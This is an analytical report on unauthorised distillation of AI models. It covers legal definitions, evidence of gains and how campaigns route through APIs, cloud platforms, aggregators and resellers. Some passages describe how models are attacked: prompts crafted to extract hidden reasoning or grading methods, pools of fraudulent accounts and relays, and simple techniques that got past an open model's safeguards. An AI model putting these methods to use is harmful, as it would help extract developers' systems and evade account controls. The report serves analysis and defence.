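# Coordinated defence against unauthorised AI model distillation: developers, cloud providers and governments

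## What distillation is and when it is called theft

Distillation means training one artificial intelligence (AI) model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely distil their own products. Google, for example, distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Academics distil commercial models too, and developers mostly accept this as long as nobody builds a competing product.

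A company can also distil a rival's model against the rival's wishes, by collecting the model's answers through customer accounts. Since early 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have reported large covert campaigns of this kind, and OpenAI and Anthropic have named Chinese developers as responsible. The US government has taken up the complaint. Because the campaigns run through many accounts and several platforms, each company holds only part of the evidence, so most proposals for defence involve companies and governments sharing what they know. What they may lawfully do depends partly on whether such distillation is a wrong and, if so, what kind.

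### How a student learns from a teacher

Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google described distillation in 2015. In their version, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities. Given a photograph of a husky, a teacher might put 80% on "husky", 19% on "wolf" and 1% on "cat", and a student learns more from those figures than from the label "husky" alone. Outsiders seldom have access to these probabilities. A customer of a large language model sends requests through an application programming interface (API), which connects the customer's software to the model, and normally gets text back. Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that the term "distillation" has since expanded to cover training on that text.

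Developers train a language model in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. In post-training, it learns to imitate good solutions to problems (supervised fine-tuning), then attempts hard problems itself and receives a reward when it succeeds (reinforcement learning). *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes how a stronger model's outputs can help at each stage.

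The simplest way to use the teacher's answers is as training examples. The student's developer sends the teacher many questions, stores each one with its answer, and trains the student to give the same answers. The questions determine which skills the student learns, so a developer who wants a student that programs better asks programming questions.

A developer can also use the teacher's outputs as grades. Reinforcement learning needs a way to score the student's attempts. A simple program can check a sum, but only a capable model can assess harder tasks, such as CNAS's example of converting a whole codebase into another programming language with every feature intact. The developer can send the student's attempts to the teacher and turn its scores into rewards, so the teacher's own wording need never enter the student's training data. Finally, a teacher can clean data that the developer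 already holds by picking out duplicates, junk and subtle reasoning errors.

Ordinary customers also ask models to generate data, grade answers and tidy up datasets for innocent reasons, and it is rarely possible to tell from a single request how the sender will use the reply.

### Why developers hide the reasoning

Recent models write out their working, often at length, before they answer. Developers usually hide the full working from users, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) calls it "protected reasoning". The final answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, while the working contains the steps that led to it. A student trained on the working gets examples of how to solve such problems as well as the solutions.

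Would-be distillers therefore try to extract the model's reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its brief, *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), treats reasoning as one of the most urgent targets. An attacker may ask for step-by-step reasoning on hard scientific questions and store each question, answer and chain of reasoning together. A less direct approach is to submit a draft chain of reasoning and ask the model to criticise and improve it. The brief also describes attackers who ask a model to grade another answer and then explain its full grading method, including its criteria and how it spots mistakes.

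### Copying behaviour and stealing weights

Distilling a model is different from stealing its weights, the numbers that training has set, which for a leading model fill a file of perhaps several terabytes. Someone who steals that file has the complete model and can run or modify it without the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into it. A distiller sees only the model's replies and still needs a base model of its own, computing power and competent engineers. According to Toner, distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of developing a model, but does not let them "steal" one wholesale.

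The distinction matters for defence as well as for law. US developers have spent heavily on guarding their weights against hackers and disloyal employees, but those precautions do little against distillers, who get access as customers.

### Competing definitions

Authorised distillation takes place inside one company or under a permissive licence from the developer of an open model, and some developers sell tools for it. Adversarial distillation is, roughly, covert distillation without the permission of the teacher's developer. Sources that agree on this basic meaning disagree about exactly what it covers. The Frontier Model Forum and CNAS define it differently from H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which uses the term "model extraction attack".

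| Definition | Broken terms or access rules | Foreign adversary | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Usual, but no strict condition | No condition | No condition |
| CNAS | Required, as "unauthorized access" | Required | Required |
| H.R. 8283 | Required; breach of a no-training term is enough | Absent from the definition of an attack; the bill's measures reach only foreign parties | Only evidence of purpose |

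The House bill treats extraction as an attack if it does any one of three things: gets round access controls, uses false credentials, or breaches a term that specifically forbids training on the model's outputs. A customer who signs up honestly, pays, and trains a small model on the answers could therefore qualify if the terms forbid it. The number and pattern of requests count only as evidence of what the customer was trying to do.

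The foreign element is in the bill's separate definition of an "entity of concern". This covers foreign firms based in or controlled from China, Russia and certain other designated countries, as well as any foreign person who carries out a model extraction attack. A Paris start-up that carried out such an attack would therefore fall under the bill, while CNAS would leave it out unless it worked for a foreign adversary. American firms fall outside both. Elon Musk conceded in court in 2026 that xAI, the American AI company he founded, had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, according to *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* (Tishler, 2026). If xAI broke OpenAI's terms in doing so, its conduct would fit the bill's description of an attack but have no consequence under the bill.

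Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the legislation but objects to its reliance on terms of service. These private contracts differ between providers, change often, and forbid plenty of conduct that poses little security risk. Maldonado would define the offence as intentional account fraud combined with systematic extraction, which would exclude the honest customer described above. Congress has not settled on a definition. The bill's sponsor kept the original wording when he offered the text again in June 2026 as an amendment to House Rules Committee Print 119–33. A separate bill from October would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, work out a definition with industry, as MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports.

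### Is it theft?

Representative Bill Huizenga, who sponsored H.R. 8283, calls model extraction attacks "theft of US intellectual property", according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. The same article reports that the House committee on competition with China wants the Commerce Department to treat them as industrial espionage. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been more careful, speaking of covert, industrial-scale campaigns that "cross the line into IP theft". The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that Chinese officials drew a similar distinction in talks with the Commerce Department in July 2026. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitment.

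Sokhansanj, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, rejects the word "theft". A distiller takes neither weights nor source code and cannot see the model's inner workings. Any theft would therefore have to be of intellectual property contained in the model's outputs, and none of the kinds Sokhansanj considers fits well.

**Copyright** is the weakest of them. US law requires a human author. A federal appeals court applied that rule to AI-generated work in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026 (Tiwari, 2026, *Learning or Extraction?*). Copyright does protect a model's software code, but distillation does not copy that code. OpenAI has a further difficulty because its terms assign the rights in outputs to the user.

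**Trade secrets** are the main point of dispute. To qualify, information must have economic value because others do not know it, and its owner must take reasonable measures to keep it secret. Model weights easily meet this test, but answers that any subscriber can obtain do not, at least when taken individually. US law also expressly permits reverse engineering, which means studying a lawfully acquired product to learn how it works.

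The precedent usually cited is *Compulife v. Newman*. The defendants used a bot to collect some 43 million quotes in four days from a public life-insurance website and built a competing service. Although anyone could see each quote for free, the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in 2020 that the database as a whole could be a trade secret, and that taking it by machine at a volume no human could match might be "improper means". The court upheld liability in 2024. Tishler, a trade-secret litigator, thinks a court could easily apply this reasoning to adversarial distillation. On this view, the secret is everything the model has learned, which its developer chose to release only through controlled access.

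Sokhansanj replies that *Compulife* concerned a proprietary database and allegations of copied code. Tiwari adds a difference that seems harder to overcome. Visitors to a public website have only implicit permission, and the court could say that a bot exceeded it, whereas a paying API customer has express permission to send requests, often in large numbers.

The best answer to Sokhansanj accepts much of this but focuses on how the distiller obtained the outputs. *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, a post on the blog Legal Layer, argues that reverse engineering protects people who hold a product without restrictions, which API customers never do because they have agreed not to build a competing model with the outputs. Someone who also uses fake accounts and disguises where requests come from has an even weaker claim to that protection. The post acknowledges the main objection, that this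 turns a breach of contract into a trade-secret claim and lets private companies rewrite a federal statute through their terms. The objection is strong when the account was genuine but much weaker when the distiller lied to get access, because the deception does not depend on any contract term about training.

Events have also weakened one of Sokhansanj's premises. In July 2026 Sokhansanj saw no evidence that distillers could obtain full non-public reasoning, but allowed that the case would be different if they could. On 30 September OpenAI reported a campaign to extract such reasoning, and linked a core part of it to people connected with the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Moonshot has previously denied building its models through distillation. According to International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, Anthropic has also said that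 new safeguards cut the reasoning extracted on its platform by a factor of 10 to 100, which implies that a good deal was getting out before. Hidden reasoning looks far more like a secret than an ordinary answer does. But the operators manipulated the model into reproducing the text rather than breaking encryption or entering a database, and a court would have to decide whether something a customer can coax out of a product was ever properly guarded.

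**Breach of contract** is the simplest claim. The large providers forbid customers to train competing models on outputs, so a customer who does this breaches the contract. But a contract binds only those who agree to it, and a developer who buys outputs from a middleman or finds them online may not have agreed to those terms. A breach is also not theft in the usual sense. Sokhansanj argues that if every violation of a website's terms counted as theft, the word would have no limit.

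**Fraud and unauthorised access** offer the strongest basis for criminal charges. The main statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits accessing computers without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the statute concerns which parts of a system a person may enter, not their motives. A subscriber who uses a valid account for a forbidden purpose therefore probably does not violate it. The case for liability is stronger if a provider has blocked a distiller who then returns under a false name. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered others' credentials on a public state website to reach protected records. CNAS thinks that using fraudulent credentials may also support a charge of wire fraud.

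The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that wants Congress to adopt tougher measures, concedes part of Sokhansanj's case by accepting that outputs themselves are not trade secrets. But it thinks campaigns that use thousands of fraudulent accounts probably violate the computer-fraud statute. It adds that prosecutors can seldom enforce such charges against people in China. No US court has yet ruled on whether distillation misappropriates a trade secret. For now, "theft" is a poor description of training on answers from an honest account. The term is contestable when a distiller uses false identities to extract reasoning that the developer tried to hide.

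### From DeepSeek R1 to the disclosures of February 2026

The dispute began in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American systems at what appeared to be a fraction of the cost. The chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion of market value in one day. Soon afterwards, Microsoft and OpenAI investigated whether DeepSeek had improperly taken large amounts of data from OpenAI's models to build R1, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. They were suspicious partly because DeepSeek's chatbot sometimes pointed users to OpenAI's interface when they asked how DeepSeek had made it. This was weak evidence, since a model can learn to give such answers from OpenAI outputs that other people have posted online.

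Later in 2025 Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled companies from using its model, Claude. In February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the House committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work and of finding new ways round its access restrictions. Google reported a rise in attempts to extract its models' capabilities but did not name the developers behind them. Anthropic published the most detailed account that month, attributing more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. All three American companies called the activity they had found a breach of their terms of service.

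## How much a distiller gains

The case for joint defence depends on how much distillation improves the distiller's model. A small gain would hardly justify passing customers' data between rivals or turning away legitimate business. No outsider has measured the gain for any of the accused companies, so the evidence is indirect. Most of it comes from experiments on smaller models and from estimates of how much text the distillers collected.

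### Savings in computing power

*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the most useful overall estimate. Epoch, which tracks AI development, examined whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could keep up. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, combined.

In Epoch's main test case, which involved no deception, DeepSeek used the output of its own R1 model to train several versions of Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Matching these models' scores on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, by ordinary pre-training would have taken at least a hundred times as much computing power. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it would have taken only several times as much. Scores on the two tests also fell at very different rates as the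 trained models got smaller.

| Model | Active parameters (weights in use at a time) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student scores 86% as high as its teacher on MATH but only 36% as high on AIME, a harder mathematics competition. Distillation can therefore look very effective or weak, depending on the test chosen.

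Epoch therefore looked for savings that held up across many tests, but the evidence was limited. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens (the words and word fragments that models process). Distillation was only part of the training method, so Epoch treats sixfold as an upper bound on its saving. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch believes are several times smaller than the models they were distilled from, do nearly as well on many tests but are often worse at recalling facts. Epoch weakly infers from such cases that distillation reduces the computing power needed for a broad range of skills several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it. A distiller who wants one narrow skill could save much more.

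These figures probably overstate how much a covert distiller would gain. DeepSeek and OpenAI had unrestricted use of their own teacher models, including the complete reasoning, while a customer normally sees only the answer and a summary of the reasoning.

### Counting the tokens

Anthropic's February 2026 disclosure counted 16 million exchanges with Claude. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens, rounding the lower figure down from 160 billion. The estimate depends on the assumed length. An exchange in which the model works through a programming task might well run that long, but a request to grade one short answer would not.

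CNAS uses the estimate to argue that, even if the data were divided among the three companies, each company's share would exceed "by orders of magnitude" the entire dataset on which DeepSeek fine-tuned R1. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimates that dataset at 6.4 billion tokens, assuming 8,000 tokens for each of its 800,000 examples.

"Orders of magnitude" implies a factor of at least a hundred. An equal third of Lambert's total is 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times R1's dataset, and even the whole total is only 23 to 63 times as large. The companies' actual shares were also far from equal, as Anthropic's figures for each company show when combined with Lambert's range.

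| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Estimated tokens | Multiple of R1's fine-tuning set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.4–3.8 billion | 0.2–0.6 |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 32–85 billion | 5–13 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 122–325 billion | 19–51 |

DeepSeek therefore took less from Claude than the dataset that CNAS chose for comparison contains. Epoch's later article assumes 5,000 tokens per example, which reduces the estimated size of R1's dataset to 4 billion tokens. The companies' combined total reaches 100 times that size only at the top of Lambert's range, and no single company's share does, so "orders of magnitude" is an exaggeration.

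MiniMax and Moonshot still obtained a substantial amount of data. For comparison, Olmo 3's fine-tuning set held 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thinks a developer could reasonably use ten times as many. But he expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model.

Only part of the raw traffic becomes training data, however, because a distiller discards some answers and may use thousands of tokens to clean or grade a few examples. On the other hand, Anthropic could count only the campaigns it detected on its own service. The content of the tokens may also matter more than their number, and a small, well-chosen set can be worth collecting. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation, describes researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual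 examples for training a Qwen model. Epoch similarly concludes from R1 that a limited amount of fine-tuning on written-out reasoning can turn a base model into a competent reasoner.

### What hidden reasoning adds

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes an internal study that tested the value of that content. Researchers trained copies of the same pretrained student on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. One copy learned from what a customer normally sees: the teacher's final answers, summaries of its reasoning and its use of software tools. Another learned from the teacher's exact reasoning. The researchers then compared the students' cyber skills.

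After supervised fine-tuning, the student with the exact reasoning usually did better, but most of that lead disappeared once both students went through reinforcement learning. According to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, the student with the exact reasoning stayed ahead only at the largest computing budget OpenAI tested, and trailed at smaller ones. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* specifies that this was an inference budget, meaning the computing a finished model uses to work on a problem.

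OpenAI concludes that protecting reasoning can limit the spread of offensive cyber skills. The results support this better for users who can afford long runs, including well-funded attackers, than for everyone else. Because both students learned from the teacher, the study doesn't show how much either gained over a model trained without distilled data.

Other experiments suggest that a distiller can gain a good deal without the exact reasoning. In *CoT-Proxy* (2026), researchers trained students on summaries of the reasoning instead. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 5.8% to 21.7% on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software. Its score fell to 5.1% when the researchers switched off its own reasoning, so the improvement depended on the student thinking before it acted. They also trained smaller students on summaries shuffled between unrelated steps, and concluded that the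 gain came from the content of the summaries, not merely from having a summary at each step.

A distiller can also reconstruct missing reasoning. *TraceForge* (2026) describes an earlier method, Trace Inversion, which trains a model to write plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and, if available, a summary. Student models trained on this invented reasoning could outperform those trained on answers alone. In some settings they also outperformed students trained on the original reasoning, although the results for programming were weaker.

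Fragments of a teacher's reasoning seem to be much less useful than the full text. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) reports an experiment with student models that carry out tasks on websites. Students trained on the teacher's full written reasoning completed 41.5% of tasks, and those trained with no reasoning completed 33.6%. Students trained on only the first 500 characters of each passage of reasoning completed 31.0%, and those trained on only the first 250 completed 26.8%. The researchers suspect that the students learned to break off mid-thought. A defence that exposes only fragments of reasoning could therefore leave a distiller who trains on them worse off than one who ignores the reasoning, at least until the distiller learns to discard the fragments.

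In the same experiment, the student's success rate dropped to 24.4% when the researchers gave the teacher a larger thinking budget. They suspect that the teacher did more of its thinking out of sight and wrote down a condensed version. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (August 2026) reports that builders of open models have had similar difficulty using the strongest models as teachers and often get better results from a smaller one.

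### The main cause of Chinese progress, or one of several?

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general index of capability. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. In September 2026, US agencies described distillation as core to Chinese AI development, and a US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. NDTV reports that two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling distillation one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The official and the two other sources were all anonymous, and none gave a measurement.

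Distillation is common in China. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, recruitment notices and other documents, and found that the practice had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, based on the foundation's own reading of Chinese research, calls distillation "essential" to the rise of Chinese models. Widespread use shows that developers find the method worthwhile, but not how good their models would be without it.

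CNAS tries to fill that gap by inference. It argues that well-run companies facing fierce competition would be unlikely to put so much effort into covert campaigns if the campaigns brought little benefit. China also has a less developed market for expert-written data and reinforcement learning environments, which suggests that its developers get such material from American models.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) draws a different conclusion from much the same facts. Beren, who works at the AI company Zyphra, argues that developers distil because it is far cheaper and easier than hiring experts. China has plenty of experts and could build an industry around hiring them if it had to. On this view, a complete cut-off would slow Chinese developers and raise their costs, but would not stop them.

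Beren's more technical argument is that another model's answers are of little direct use in reinforcement learning, where the student learns from its own attempts. He considers reinforcement learning the source of the real leaps in capability. The answers help mainly at the beginning, because the student earns no reward until it solves a problem. Even that help isn't essential, since DeepSeek trained an early version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, with no examples of reasoning to start from. The process was less efficient, though, and the result somewhat odd.

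Lambert largely agrees, and expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of training. He thinks distillation is most valuable when a developer enters a new field, such as advanced physics problems, where American developers are far ahead. He also doubts that Chinese developers gain much by having the strongest American models grade their student models' attempts, because such grading is unreliable and the American models are expensive.

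Both writers have first-hand knowledge of the work and a stake in it. Zyphra trains on other companies' models, and Lambert helps build open ones. But their account of the mechanism is more specific than the officials', and it fits OpenAI's finding that reinforcement learning removed much of the advantage from exact reasoning. The evidence better supports calling distillation "one factor among several", though a several-fold saving in computing power matters a lot to companies short of chips.

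A direct test would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS says no analyst can do this because the developer keeps the starting model and its training data private, the distilled text is scattered across several American hosts, and training at this scale would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Comparing finished models does not avoid the problem. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than in abstract puzzles. This may be because science and programming skills are easier to distil, or because developers with limited computing power concentrated on the skills that customers pay for. Once one Chinese developer has absorbed distilled skills into an open-weight model, others can distil that model without contacting an American company. A clean comparison would also be hard to build because, as Beren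 points out, models' written reasoning is now all over the internet.

A well-documented campaign's contribution to a particular model may still be unclear. When Moonshot denied in July 2026 that its Kimi K3 was the product of distillation, even OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it "too early" to judge, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI later disclosed extraction attempts that had peaked late that month, but did not say how many had worked.

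### Skills without safeguards

American companies also argue that distillation is unsafe because a student acquires its teacher's skills without its safeguards. This is partly true, because some safeguards sit outside the model, such as filters that check requests and restrictions on who may open an account, and a student cannot learn those from text. OpenAI also worries that a student trained on many harmless answers about code and defensive security will pick up skills that are equally useful to attackers. However, the student's developer can add its own safeguards.

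The main test case is GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Zhipu (now also called Z.ai) launched in August 2026. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports Anthropic's allegation that Zhipu extracted cyber capabilities from leading American models to develop it. Zhipu's own description, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain over the previous version, GLM-5.2, to post-training, and says that cyber skill grew faster than the company expected. Both accounts could be true, because a developer would use most distilled examples in post-training.

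GLM-5.3's abilities are easier to establish than their origin. The National Institute of Standards and Technology called it the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far and estimated that it trailed leading American systems by about four months (The Straits Times, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*). In Anthropic's tests on flaws in the Chrome browser's code, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted for fear of misuse (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). The security firm Irregular found a wider gap, with GLM-5.3 completing three of 13 simulated attacks at least once and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completing nine of ten in a separate assessment that was not identical.

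GLM-5.2 had also lagged by four months. CAISI, the institute's AI testing centre, found that the model, released in June, matched the cyber skills of a Claude model from February. UK AISI, the British government body, made the same comparison on its narrower cyber tasks. On these estimates, GLM-5.3 kept pace with a fast-moving frontier, a considerable achievement, but did not catch up.

Its safeguards were weak, though not absent. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. But Irregular saw no refusals in its offensive tests, and Anthropic got past the safeguards with fairly simple techniques. GLM-5.2's record was more mixed. CAISI found that it would help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but appeared harder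 to manipulate than other Chinese open-weight models. In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's models complied with 95 to 100% of harmful requests that used publicly known tricks, compared with 5 to 12% for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*. Distillation alone can't explain the quality of these safeguards, because it varies too much from one Chinese model to the next.

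Open weights create a separate problem, whether or not the model's developer has ever used distillation. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can alter it. Anthropic found that it could weaken GLM-5.3's refusals while the model still performed most normal tasks. CAISI says that users can get round the safeguards of any self-hosted open-weight model, however robust they are.

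## How a campaign is divided among companies

Once a developer publishes a distilled model's weights, it cannot take them back, so defenders need to interfere while the distiller is still collecting the teacher model's answers. The distiller's requests may pass through several companies that hold different records, and the company running the teacher model may know very little about who is sending them.

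### Four kinds of sign

CNAS sorts the evidence of a campaign into four kinds. Prompt signs are in the text of a request, such as a demand for written-out reasoning or for grades based on a detailed rubric. Identity signs include the account's email address, age, billing details and means of payment. Network signs show where a request came from and whether the sender used an anonymising service. Behaviour signs appear over time, such as hundreds of accounts using the same template or all switching to a new model soon after its release.

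Anthropic's February 2026 disclosure, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, includes an example prompt, modelled on real traffic, that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Any business might send that prompt, but Anthropic became suspicious because variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. A company can notice such a pattern only if it sees many of the requests and can connect the accounts behind them.

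### Routes to the teacher

The simplest route is an account with the developer itself. The developer then receives all four kinds of sign, although the distiller may have falsified some of them. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, operators affiliated with Alibaba reached Claude through nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts with disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, and routed the traffic through home internet connections. When Anthropic banned these accounts, the operators quickly moved to a second pool. Distillers also save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams, according to a joint advisory from three US agencies, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). (CISA is the Cybersecurity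 and Infrastructure Security Agency.)

Cloud platforms also run some developers' models. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, the request goes to Amazon, and Anthropic may see little or nothing of it. Amazon promises customers not to share their inputs or the model's outputs with the model's developer. Businesses value that promise, but it can leave Amazon as the only company able to recognise a campaign on Bedrock. Amazon also has less reason than Anthropic to look for one. CNAS points out that cloud platforms gain from offering as many leading models as possible and don't depend on any particular developer staying ahead. The large platforms also host open-weight models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot. The platforms' contracts with American developers can leave it unclear which company should stop a campaign.

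Aggregators add another company between the customer and the model host. A service such as OpenRouter gives customers one interface to many developers' models, and software firms use it to find the cheapest suitable model or to keep working when one provider has an outage. It can send requests under its own credentials and from its own network, so the host sees OpenRouter instead of the customer. It may also spread one customer's requests over several hosts. The aggregator holds the records that would link those requests, but has no obligation to share them. A distiller can also run open-source software that does the same job on its own computers. No outside company then holds the linking records, though each host still sees the account and internet address unless the distiller has disguised them.

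Transfer stations sell access to people the developer has excluded. CNAS describes a mature trade, with ready-made software for managing accounts, relay servers concentrated in Hong Kong and Singapore, and shopfronts on Chinese marketplaces, where the leading Claude reseller had completed more than 50,000 transactions. One station, CloseAI, lists the cost of banned accounts among its ordinary operating expenses. Many customers are developers and researchers who want a model they cannot buy at home, and their requests make a distiller's requests harder to spot. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated traffic. Hackers and other malicious users also get anonymous premium access through similar middleware and automated sign-ups, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026).

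A distiller may not need to contact the model host. Some proxy services save their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought such transcripts from data vendors, and that MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company with no obvious links to it. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, from which Anthropic infers that MiniMax built it to harvest conversations. Bought transcripts are especially hard to defend against because the original requests came from people who wanted answers rather than training data, so a host could not find the distiller by examining those requests.

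Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and extracted reasoning from the exchanges. Xiaomi allegedly saved its users' sessions with its own models and replayed them to Claude later. Such prompts come from people doing real tasks, so they look much more natural than a distiller's template. They also carried those people's secrets to an American company. Anthropic found working credentials for a Russian government database among the material DeepSeek forwarded.

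The table shows who can see each kind of sign on each route. It follows CNAS's description of the supply chain and adds bought transcripts.

| Route | Prompt | Identity | Network | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | Developer | Developer, as the customer registered | Developer | Developer, on its own service only |
| Cloud platform | Platform; developer sees little or nothing | Platform | Platform | Platform, on its own service only |
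| Commercial aggregator | Aggregator and host | Aggregator | Aggregator | Aggregator sees the whole; each host sees a fragment |
| Aggregator software run by the distiller | Host | Host, unless the account is false | Host, unless disguised | Each host sees a fragment |
| Transfer station | Host, and the station if it forwards requests | Station, in some cases; host sees a bought or false account | Station, in some cases; host sees a relay | Host sees many customers mixed together |
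| Bought transcripts | Host sees the original user's request | Seller may know the buyer | No trace of the distiller at the host | No trace of the distiller at the host |

Every route that ends in a live request requires some host to receive a readable prompt, because the model could not answer it otherwise. A distiller can falsify an identity or borrow a network connection, but it still has to request the outputs it wants. However, prompts are also the customer data that companies have most reason to keep private.

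### The campaigns in figures

The 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure came through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The company's September report describes further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gives volumes for five of them. Each daily average below is a volume divided by the number of days it covers, counting "between May and July" as three full months.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Daily average |
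|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The totals cover very different lengths of time, so they are a poor guide to who collected fastest. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. DeepSeek's total for those two weeks in July was also 80 times the number of exchanges Anthropic had attributed to it in February. But some of the July exchanges served DeepSeek's paying customers, and Anthropic does not say what share of the July total became training data.

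Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in June. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that this accusation covered 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The two Alibaba counts overlap in May and early June, so they should not be added together. At most 28.8 million exchanges can appear in both, which means at least 122 million in the later count were not in the earlier one. Either the campaign grew sharply after 5 June, or Anthropic had at first seen only a small part of it.

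The load on each account varied even more than the totals. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from just over 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account, which a limit on heavy users might catch. Moonshot's relay sent almost 300,000 requests over ten days through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six a day per account, which is less than many ordinary subscribers send.

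Google's published case is smaller, at more than 100,000 prompts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes them as intended to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning in the language of the user's question. The breadth of the questions suggested an attempt to reproduce that reasoning across many tasks in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack as it happened and protected the reasoning. It attributes such attempts in general to private firms and researchers around the world, a wider group than the Chinese developers who dominate the other disclosures.

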